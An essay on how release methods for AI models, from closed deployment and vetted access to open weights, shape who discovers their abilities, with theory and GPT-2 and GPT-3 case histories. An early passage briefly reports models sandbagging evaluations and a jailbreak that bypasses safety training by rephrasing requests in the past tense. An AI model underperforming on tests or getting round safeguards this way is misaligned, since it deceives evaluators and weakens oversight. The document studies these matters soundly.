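# How the way an AI model is released affects who discovers what it can do

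## The ways of releasing a model and what each lets outsiders learn

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions or drafting a contract. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek make these models by training them on very large amounts of text and other data. When training ends, the company has to decide who may use the model. It can keep the model for its own staff, give chosen organisations access, sell access to anyone who will pay, or publish the model itself for anyone to download. This choice affects who discovers what the model can do, although most of the argument over it has concerned safety, profit and the concentration of power. Developers do not fully know what a model can do when training ends, and anyone who can experiment with it can find out more.

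### Why a developer does not know everything its model can do

A language model acquires its abilities through training, whereas programmers write ordinary software step by step. The developer writes a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the model does better on some measurable target, such as predicting the next word of a text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that such a target captures only part of what the developer wants, which makes the resulting abilities hard to predict. It is also hard to identify the abilities by examining the finished weights, because what the model has learned is spread across a great many of them and the methods for tracing one behaviour rest on large simplifying assumptions.

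Developers' tests mostly find what the testers thought to look for. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. In other work, researchers got around a model's safety training just by putting a forbidden request into the past tense. Some models have also performed worse on tests than they could have, which researchers call sandbagging.

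Even a well-chosen test understates what a model can do if the tester only asks the question and marks the answer. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting, tools or further training. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, such as asking the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, or having several copies criticise one another. Another is to build a scaffold, a program that guides the model through repeated attempts. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

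*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) measured how much OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini improved when stronger models wrote scaffolds for it, with the model itself left unchanged. Asked directly, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 accuracy across the study's benchmarks. With the scaffolds, it averaged 0.763 over 57 runs. Every run beat the direct approach, and the best reached 0.912. Part of the gain may be due to the scaffold rather than GPT-5.4-mini, since a stronger model designed it, and it is unclear how much. Even so, two people with access to the same model could have formed very different opinions of it, depending on whether they used a scaffold.

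Elicitation also takes time. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that tested elicitation techniques on models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release. Developers also keep learning what their own models can do. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers had used the model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The publication date doesn't establish when the researchers first suspected the model could do this, but outsiders went three months without the result, which is a long time.

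### From closed deployment to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar spectrum with seven. In the latter, users at the first level cannot interact with the model. The second level is hosted access, through one particular application. The third is access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The fourth is an API that also allows fine-tuning, meaning further training for the user's own purposes. The last three levels all involve open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. They differ in whether the training data and code are also released, and in what the licence forbids.

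That spectrum sorts releases by how much of the model users can access, but not by who the users are. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) treats who may use a model as a separate matter, along with what they may use it for and how both change over time. Combining depth of access with who gets it gives six options worth distinguishing.

| Option | Who can query the model | Who can alter it | Who can inspect the weights | Who sees how others use it | Who can publish findings | Who can withdraw access |
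|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed deployment | Developer's staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations and people | Developer; users where it offers fine-tuning | Developer | Developer | Approved users, within the programme's terms | Developer, sometimes on a government's order |
| Enterprise-only access | Business customers | Developer; customers where it offers fine-tuning | Developer | Developer, within contract limits | Customers, within contract limits | As above |
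| Public API | Anyone who signs up | Developer; users where it offers fine-tuning | Developer | Developer; app makers see their own users | Anyone, within the terms of service | As above |
| Consumer product | Anyone who signs up | Developer | Developer | Developer | Anyone, within the terms of service | As above |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware or a hosting service | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody as a whole; hosts see their own traffic | Anyone | Nobody, once people hold copies |

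Under closed deployment, outsiders mostly learn what the company decides to tell them. Vetted access lets some outsiders use the model under certain conditions. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to security teams and life scientists who pass a verification programme, and by default it keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's help page, approval is not automatic and access is limited to internal security work, so an approved firm may not build a customer-facing product on it. This limit presumably makes the scheme more likely to reveal software flaws than new consumer applications.

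Access limited to vetted users can still be broad, and it need not be secret. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI has also asked participants to share what they discover, and has given one of its cyber models to American and British government evaluators.

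A company can offer the same model to different users with different safeguards. Mythos 5.2, which has restricted access, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards that block or limit risky work. On one test of scientific research, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted version 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. For its cybersecurity tests, the company lists only the restricted version's scores. Similarly, OpenAI lets approved defenders past some of the filters that would block a member of the public. An outsider who gets a refusal from the public version learns about the safeguard but little about the underlying model's ability.

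Enterprise-only access selects users by their business rather than by the risk they pose, though the two overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* is a form for "vetted enterprise customers" and security practitioners, who must supply identification and describe their professional use. A business customer will try a model on its own problems, but it has less reason to experiment with unusual uses and even less to tell competitors what worked.

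The order of the next two options depends on whether one counts the tests each user can run or the number of users. Bengio and colleagues place an API further along than a hosted application, because users can write code that sends the model thousands of variations of a request and records the results. But a hosted application reaches many more people. In early December 2026 OpenAI said that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Most of these users will never run a formal experiment, but together they bring the model a wider range of problems than any testing team could write down.

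In every option except open weights, the developer keeps the model on machines it controls. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as an interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. For example, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, and the company shut off all access to both. According to the German broadcaster DW, the restrictions lasted about three weeks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies also regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments done on them, and that safety filters can make some studies impossible, such as simulations of how people really talk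 online.

Open weights let users study a model's internals, retrain it, remove its safeguards and run it on private data that a hospital or bank could not send elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues think the wider pool of developers and researchers makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find both good applications and harmful flaws. Some of what people learn also applies to other models. For example, attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

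A company that publishes a model's weights generally has no record of what users ask for, as it would if it hosted the model, and Kapoor and colleagues count this as a handicap in improving the model later. Without the training data, which the download leaves out, researchers cannot easily trace where a bias came from or check whether the model had already seen the test questions. Many people who are free to download a model also cannot do much with it, so *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access and considers whether users have the resources to run a system, find it usable, and get any use from it.

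Developers can also move a model along this order over time. In a staged release, they give it to larger and larger groups, with a review between steps, hoping that early users will find the worst problems.

### What there is to learn, and how it spreads

Knowing what a model can do is different from knowing how somebody could misuse it, and both are different from knowing what it is useful for.

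Capability is the easiest of these to communicate. Discovering it may require skilled elicitation and a version of the model with few safeguards, but a sentence or a score can often convey the result, and developers have commercial reasons to advertise it.

People who discover ways to misuse a model tend not to share them widely. A criminal who finds a way around a safeguard does not want it fixed, and a researcher who finds the same method may keep quiet until the developer has fixed the problem. If the model is hosted, the developer may be the first to notice the misuse, through its own logs, and then decides how much to disclose.

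Finding out whether a model is useful for a problem depends on people who have that problem. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of developers adapting open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. An AI company's staff may not speak the language and would not recognize a bad clinical note. High test scores are no substitute for this knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses in more than 300,000 real interactions. A clinic that works out which tasks a model helps with may never write up its findings for others.

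Developers can also disclose what a model can do without releasing it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI announcing that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, but named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Outsiders learned that such models exist and roughly what they can do, without gaining the ability to do it themselves. The statement still helps rivals, because they now know that such weaknesses are worth looking for.

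A model can also spread without knowledge of what it can do. Someone who downloads open weights gets every latent ability in them, including those that nobody has yet elicited. Separate groups can make the same discovery independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, which makes it harder to trace a discovery to a particular release. "Diffusion" can refer to the spread of models, of knowledge about them or of ways of using them, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

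### Why comparing releases is difficult

In December 2026 all of these arrangements are in use. The most widely used models are open to anyone who signs up. A restricted tier above them, for approved organisations, began with Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April. Open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

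Differences in what people discover under each arrangement can't simply be credited to access, because developers choose the release method partly based on what they expect the model to do. Anthropic says it limited Mythos 5 to a small group because of the model's capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues find that several companies' safety frameworks include access restrictions for more capable models. Suppose vetted firms find fifty serious software flaws with one model while the public finds five with another. The kind of access might explain the gap, but so might a stronger model or better security researchers at the vetted firms, and the developer would have chosen both deliberately.

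The same problem can make open release look safer than it is. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that even versions tuned for harm had stayed below its threshold for high capability. If no harm is later traced to a model screened this way, that may be more because of the screening than because publishing weights is safe.

No kind of evidence avoids this problem completely. Theory can explain why more users, or more varied users, should discover more, but not how much more. Case histories of outside discoveries and records of misuse cover models only as developers chose to release them. Natural experiments, in which an event rather than a researcher determines who gets access, are better evidence when the event has little to do with the model. The June order does not quite meet that condition, because national security concerns about the models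 prompted it. In controlled tests, researchers can assign access at random, but only to models they can already get. Measurements of lag, the time before a capability appears elsewhere, depend on when the first developer chose to reveal it. Usage records and surveys cover the people who gained access through a release, and what outsiders know about unreleased models comes largely from the companies that decided not to release them.

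## Theory: why the number and kind of users should matter

The idea that users discover things about a product that its maker missed is much older than AI. Researchers who have studied such discoveries in oil refining, surgical equipment and windsurfing attribute them more to users' knowledge than to their cleverness.

### What users know

In *Democratizing Innovation*, the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel (2005) points out that product developers need to know what people need, including the setting in which they will use the product, and how to build something that meets the need. Users know more about needs, while manufacturers know more about solutions. Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is hard to move from where it arose. Information about needs is often sticky, partly because needs keep changing. Von Hippel (1995) argued in *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based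 Design* that users learn what they want by using a product, so a survey taken beforehand will miss some of it. Many accountants, for example, won't know what they want from an AI model until they have used one for a few weeks.

The people most likely to invent something are those von Hippel calls lead users, who run into a need before most of the market does and expect to gain a lot from a solution. He and a colleague surveyed 136 employees of firms that used software for designing circuit boards. They asked how densely packed the firm's boards were, how satisfied the employees were with the software, and whether the firm had built or modified its own. In the group of 38 with dense boards and low satisfaction, 87% said their firm had, compared with 1% in the other group.

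Results from other fields show a similar pattern, though less starkly. In surveys covering eight kinds of product, between 10% and nearly 40% of the users surveyed had developed or modified a product for their own use. Users also made about 80% of the most important innovations in scientific instruments. The survey percentages are probably too high for users in general. People who have invented something are more likely to answer a questionnaire about inventing, and most of the samples were of people who cared a great deal about the product, such as surgeons at university clinics.

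It is also unclear how much the manufacturers would have worked out for themselves. In a study of 102 Australian libraries, about a quarter had substantially modified their computerised catalogues. Development managers at two suppliers judged about 70% of the changes to be of at least medium commercial importance. But they also said that their firms generally knew about these needs already and learned something new from only 10–20% of the changes. The managers had some reason to overstate what their firms knew. Still, the users' advantage may have been less in knowing about the needs than in caring enough to act on them before a supplier could make money from doing so.

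Some differences between AI models and library catalogues should make outsiders more important to discovery, and others less. One model can serve many different needs, and a user can try out a new use by typing a sentence, so there should be more for outsiders to find and looking should take less effort. But a developer that hosts a model can analyse what people ask it to do, which makes information about their needs less "sticky", or easier to transfer to the developer. Logs are an imperfect substitute for the user's own knowledge, because they often don't show whether the answer was any good.

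### How the chance of discovery grows with the number of users

Suppose a model has a useful application that nobody has noticed, and each user has the same small probability *p* of finding it, independently of everyone else. One user misses it with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* users miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p* is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*Np*), so it depends almost entirely on *Np*, the average number of users who would find the application. Some invented figures illustrate this.

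| Group | *N* | *p* | *Np* | Chance that someone finds the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group of ordinary users | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| The general public | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 99.995% |
| Specialists, for a use in their field | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | About 63% |
| The same specialists, for a use outside their field | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | About 0.01% |

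In this example, a specialist is a hundred times as likely as an ordinary user to find a use in the specialist's own field, so 1,000 specialists are about as likely to find one as 100,000 ordinary users. To be 95% sure that someone finds it, a developer would need about 3,000 specialists or 300,000 ordinary users.

The same figures can describe waiting times. If *p* is each user's chance of finding the application in a month and users search at a steady rate, a thousand ordinary users would take 100 months on average to find it, the specialists one month, and the public about three days. Waiting times may be the more realistic way to think about release, because somebody will usually make a discovery eventually and the number of users affects how soon.

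When access is vetted, the choice of users therefore matters as much as their number. A thousand good security researchers could easily find more software flaws than a much larger group of ordinary users. But they are unlikely to discover that the model is good at settling crop insurance claims, and admitting another thousand security researchers would barely help.

A developer also cannot easily fix this by picking the right people. If ten people in a million are certain to find the application and nobody else can, a random selection of 1,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. Von Hippel thinks it is very difficult to identify such people before they have invented something of general value.

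At the American manufacturer 3M, managers forecast annual sales of $146 million for the ideas from an average project that sought out lead users, compared with $18 million for products developed in the usual way. These are forecasts rather than sales, but they suggest that a vetted programme could still recover some of what it loses if it looked for people with unusual needs as well as reputable organisations.

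### Where the formula fails

The calculation for a million users is too optimistic if they copy each other. Suppose each user follows one of a thousand tutorials, and everyone with the same tutorial tries the same things. Then there are only a thousand independent searches, and the chance of a discovery falls from 99.995% to about 1%. A similar problem arises if a developer tries to replace the public with automated testing. Copies of a model could make a million attempts overnight, but they would tend to try similar things, and they would lack the experience of someone who has worked in a pharmacy for years.

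Copying does help spread a discovery once somebody has made it. Von Hippel retells the story of Larry Stanley, a windsurfer in Hawaii who began jumping waves on a board with footstraps in 1978. Within a day or two, others in his group of about ten had footstraps on their boards too. Twenty years later, a large fraction of the boards on sale included innovations that users like these had developed.

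Other discoveries stay private. If only one finder in ten tells anybody, the chance that anyone shares the discovery falls to 63% for the million ordinary users and to just under 10% for the thousand specialists. Von Hippel found that users in many fields share their innovations freely, because secrets are hard to keep, other people improve on what they share, and sharing helps their reputation. His examples include eighteenth-century ironworks as well as open-source programmers, so sharing isn't confined to hobbyists. But a business may keep a discovery secret to preserve an advantage over its competitors, and a vetted user may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

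The most serious problem is that people find harmful uses through the same kind of search. Suppose that 100 of the million users are malicious and that, because they are looking for a particular harmful use, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Vetting that kept out 95 of them would reduce that chance to about 0.5%. If the vetting also turned away half of the honest users, the chance that someone would find the useful application would still be above 99%.

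On these figures, vetting looks like a very good trade-off, but it would have to admit half a million people, whereas the larger existing programmes admit thousands. The calculation also leaves out how much good or harm each discovery does, and what other people can do about it.

### When wider access helps attackers more than defenders

Honest users also find harmful uses, and they may warn others. Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on who can make better use of it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine this question for the publication of AI research, including code and trained models.

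Publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. It makes little difference to attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway or who could not apply it. Which attackers benefit most depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight mainly helps capable groups that had just fallen short of it, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

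Software vulnerabilities do well on most of these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users' machines. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the vendor and then publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI researchers have borrowed this habit too readily, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life. For example, criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from relying on voices to recognise each other. Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on phone calls could require monitoring many innocent conversations.

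Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is bad for security in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so this is not a case against openness overall. Their examples come from a time when generated text and speech were the main worries. A model that finds software flaws belongs to the area where they think disclosure helps defenders most, provided people can fix the flaws as fast as the model finds them.

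They also reject the defence that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, and argue that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That rule is sensible for setting norms, but anyone measuring the effect of a particular release has to consider the alternatives. If a similar model was already available, the release may have changed very little.

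Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, asks how a developer could let people use a model without giving them everything they need to misuse it. Publishing only part of the model doesn't work well. Researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users couldn't use the chatbot without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Recipients can also pass on whatever the developer publishes.

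Shevlane proposes structured access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers so that people can use it as a tool without obtaining the underlying information. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by retraining the model or building their own copy. Outside researchers could still study the model's internals indirectly, for instance by sending the developer an analysis tool to run on it.

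This arrangement allows many users while keeping some ability to stop harmful searches. But somebody has to write the rules before anyone knows which uses are valuable. Shevlane notes that OpenAI did not want outside developers to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, although a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. Later in 2022, OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

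Critics of structured access object that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that handing out copies would not spread power as evenly as people assume. Each person would be free to use the technology but would have no say over how others use it, and those who are already powerful might benefit most. For example, employees cannot use their company's surveillance software to monitor their boss. This is a reasonable answer about power, but it doesn't solve the problem of discovery, because a government could not predict any better than a company which users would find something unexpected.

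### Cheaper computing and the time to prepare

Restrictions on access also become less effective as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this fall in cost with two functions. The function *f*_h converts an investment *i* into a number of computing operations, and *f*_a converts those operations into performance, so a developer who invests *i* gets performance *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, because chips become cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

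When training gets cheaper, more people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Together, these effects mean that the biggest investor reaches a new capability first, a smaller company gets there later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest investor has moved on to something else. Followers catch up only where useful performance has a ceiling. In recognising handwritten digits, for example, accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve.

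But a developer can build a model with a new capability and not notice it. Pilz and colleagues say that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first, but they also accept that a developer without rigorous tests may miss a dangerous one until the model is widely available. They expect people to explore a much broader range of uses once individuals and small research groups can train such models, because these people have broader interests than companies do. On this account, the wider search comes after the leader's, on what is by then an old model. Hosted access and open weights let outsiders start that search as soon as the leader's model comes out.

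In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might train power grid operators to deal with new kinds of cyberattack, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do.

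Toner prefers adaptation to indefinite restriction because keeping a particular capability from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, means watching more and more people as its cost falls. Watching the most advanced models is easier, since a government can concentrate on the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Toner compares restricting a capability to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

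The two ways to lengthen the buffer are to delay the spread of the capability and to foresee it sooner. Suppose a company trains a model with a dangerous capability in January, and open-weight models with the same capability appear the following January. If the company finds the capability and announces it in February, everyone else has eleven months to prepare. If nobody notices it until an outside user discovers it by chance in November, they have two months.

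Discovery and release therefore affect different ends of the buffer. Vetted access could help at both ends, if the approved users find the capability early and the model doesn't spread. Keeping a model closed gives others time to prepare only if the company searches hard and reports what it finds. Publishing the weights immediately leaves no buffer for any of the model's capabilities, including those nobody has noticed yet.

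Toner does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which is plausible given how much GPT-5.4-mini gained from scaffolding alone. Infrastructure operators may also be too slow to change their practices, or several threats may arrive at once.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI has long argued that the best way for people to prepare for advanced AI is to use each model as it arrives, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to experience the benefits and drawbacks firsthand, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still relatively low. The company also learns from how people use its systems.

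OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the assumption behind this. If AI became powerful in one sudden jump, developers would have to practice for it by treating much weaker systems with great caution. If AI improves in steps, they can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one. OpenAI now believes AI improves in steps. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, still calls iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has figured out, and says its early nervousness about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced.

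The argument fits von Hippel's account of how users learn. If people find out what they need from a product only by using it, internal testing cannot fully replace release. But learning from mistakes works best when the mistakes are small and the developer can undo them, and a developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. The steps in capability between releases also have to be small for the public. If a company uses several generations of a model internally before releasing one, the public may see a jump even though progress inside the company was steady.

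According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the 2025 statement seemed to set a burden of proof that subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The GPT-2 example does not settle this dispute, because a model can turn out to be harmless even if it was reasonable to worry about it beforehand.

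The 2025 statement allows for exceptions, saying that OpenAI may restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release technologies that an AI has developed rather than the AI itself. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI has to trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November 2026, calling for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman wants the limits to rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. The proposal is about how capable AI becomes rather than who may use it, but it puts more weight on having safeguards in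 place beforehand than on learning from release.

Staging a release may not add much if the new model can do little more than models already on sale, because the first users then have little to find. It also adds less if the developer has already elicited the dangerous capabilities, left a margin for error and set up good monitoring. Staging is most valuable to developers that do these things badly, because early users then find what the developer's own tests should have found.

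Even a careful first stage may reveal little about later ones. A developer can withhold fine-tuning at first, but then early users can't find out what fine-tuning would do. Scaffolds are harder to withhold because users usually write their own. A better scaffold may also appear long after the final stage.

### Predictions to test

If these arguments are right, the record of actual releases should contain certain patterns.

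- Outsiders' discoveries should come mostly from people with unusual or early needs, often in fields that the developer's staff know little about. If the developer had already listed most of the successful applications at launch, von Hippel's theory would add little.
- Vetted specialists should match or beat much larger groups of ordinary users on the tasks for which the programme selected them, and do worse on most others.
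- When very large numbers of people are searching, several should find the same thing independently, as nine of the Australian libraries did when each added internet search to its catalogue. Frequent duplicates would mean that a smaller release would have lost little. A discovery that only one person made, long after release, would be better evidence that wide access mattered.
- Wider release should bring forward the first harmful uses as well as the first useful ones. Defenders should cope better where a central fix is possible than where millions of people have to change their habits.
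- The biggest investors should reach new capabilities first, but outside users should sometimes be the first to recognise them. If outsiders rarely surprise the developer, closed testing may be good enough.
- Real use should lead developers to change their safeguards in ways that their own tests had not prompted, and it should do so more often after a large step in capability than after a small one.

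## Case histories: what outside users found first

Most of the well-known discoveries outsiders have made about language models involve OpenAI, which has released its models in several different ways. Some of these discoveries surprised the company much more than others, and the earliest of these releases produced few surprises.

### GPT-2 and the search for misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company had trained it in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and at first published only the smallest. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*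 (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted time to study the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones.

While the public had open weights for the smaller versions, four research groups had vetted access to the larger ones, after what OpenAI describes as extensive negotiation. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, and asked people whether the results were credible. Participants found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two largest versions credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real articles. The researchers had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 stories, so they repeated the study with a script that screened out obvious faults instead. This time, the improvement from the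 774-million version to the full model was smaller than the improvement from the 355-million version to the 774-million one. This suggested, before the final release, that the full model would add little to a risk the public already faced.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model fairly quickly learned to write consistent text in support of each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise. People who could only send prompts to a hosted model would have had trouble finding either result.

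OpenAI looked for real misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums known for disinformation or organised hatred. It found people discussing misuse but no evidence that they had tried it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the model had prompted much of their interest. They also warn that governments and skilled criminal groups are hard to observe. OpenAI had no record of what people did with the downloaded weights, so its failure to find misuse is only weak evidence that there was none.

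Within nine months, outsiders had found useful applications for GPT-2, including completing computer code, correcting grammar, writing poetry, running games and answering medical questions, although the developer of the medical system intended it only as a proof of concept. Deep TabNine, which suggests code as a programmer types, was trained on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Its developer was a former OpenAI intern, so it is not a clear example of an outsider discovering a use.

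The staged release also gave people time to work on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's first simple detector, tested on equal numbers of human and machine texts, was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. By November a better detector reached about 95% on the largest, which still isn't accurate enough for a website to rely on. If one post in a hundred came from a machine and the detector was wrong about 5% of both kinds, about five in six of the posts it flagged would be human-written. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommend combining detectors with human judgment and other signals, such as how long an author took to write a post.

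Other people had built similar models before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated it but, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish his copy. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. Staged releases can fail faster, as the image model Stable Diffusion showed in 2022. According to Solaiman, its developer planned to offer it as a hosted service for some time before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

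*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) accepts that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and suggests that a neutral third party choose the early users. This could bring in a wider range of people and reassure testers who worry that the developer will cut off their access if they publish something unflattering.

### GPT-3 and step-by-step arithmetic

OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, in May 2020. It kept the weights private and, from June, let approved users access the model through an API. One customer, the maker of the text adventure game AI Dungeon, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) points out that players could get the game to discuss anything if they gave it the right inputs, so they effectively had general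 access to GPT-3. OpenAI could choose its API customers, but it had much less control over who experimented with the model through a customer's game, which also made misuse harder to prevent.

OpenAI had already tested GPT-3's arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues cite its results for adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, a 13-billion-parameter version 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Even the full model did poorly at multiplication.

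In July 2020, API users and AI Dungeon players found that GPT-3 could solve many of the problems it had been failing if, instead of asking for the answer, they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had early API access and kept a public record of experiments with GPT-3, describes the method in *NN Inner Monologue* and says that enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic, traces part of the discovery to AI Dungeon players on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

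Gwern offers a simple model of why the method helps. If a problem has *n* steps and the language model gets each one right with probability *P*, it gets the whole problem right with probability *P*^*n*. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, which raises *P*. With five steps, raising *P* from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from about 59% to about 95%. Gwern also speculates that GPT-3 can use the text it has already written as a kind of working memory, which it cannot do if it has to answer immediately.

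Researchers now call this technique chain-of-thought prompting, after a January 2022 paper that came about 18 months after the players' discovery. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) dates the discovery to several months after GPT-3's broad deployment and cites academic papers from 2021 onwards. He also refers readers to Gwern for earlier unpublished reports, so the two accounts are compatible if Bowman counts only formal publications.

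The 18 months measure only the time until one famous paper, and other academics had published a version of the idea, the "scratchpad", in 2021. OpenAI may have heard about the technique much sooner, since its customers were discussing it in public. The researchers behind the 2022 paper worked at Google, which had large models of its own, so they might have found the technique even if OpenAI had never released GPT-3. The forum posts, such as one player's correct multiplication, showed that the technique could work but not how often, whereas the paper measured how much it helped on standard problems.

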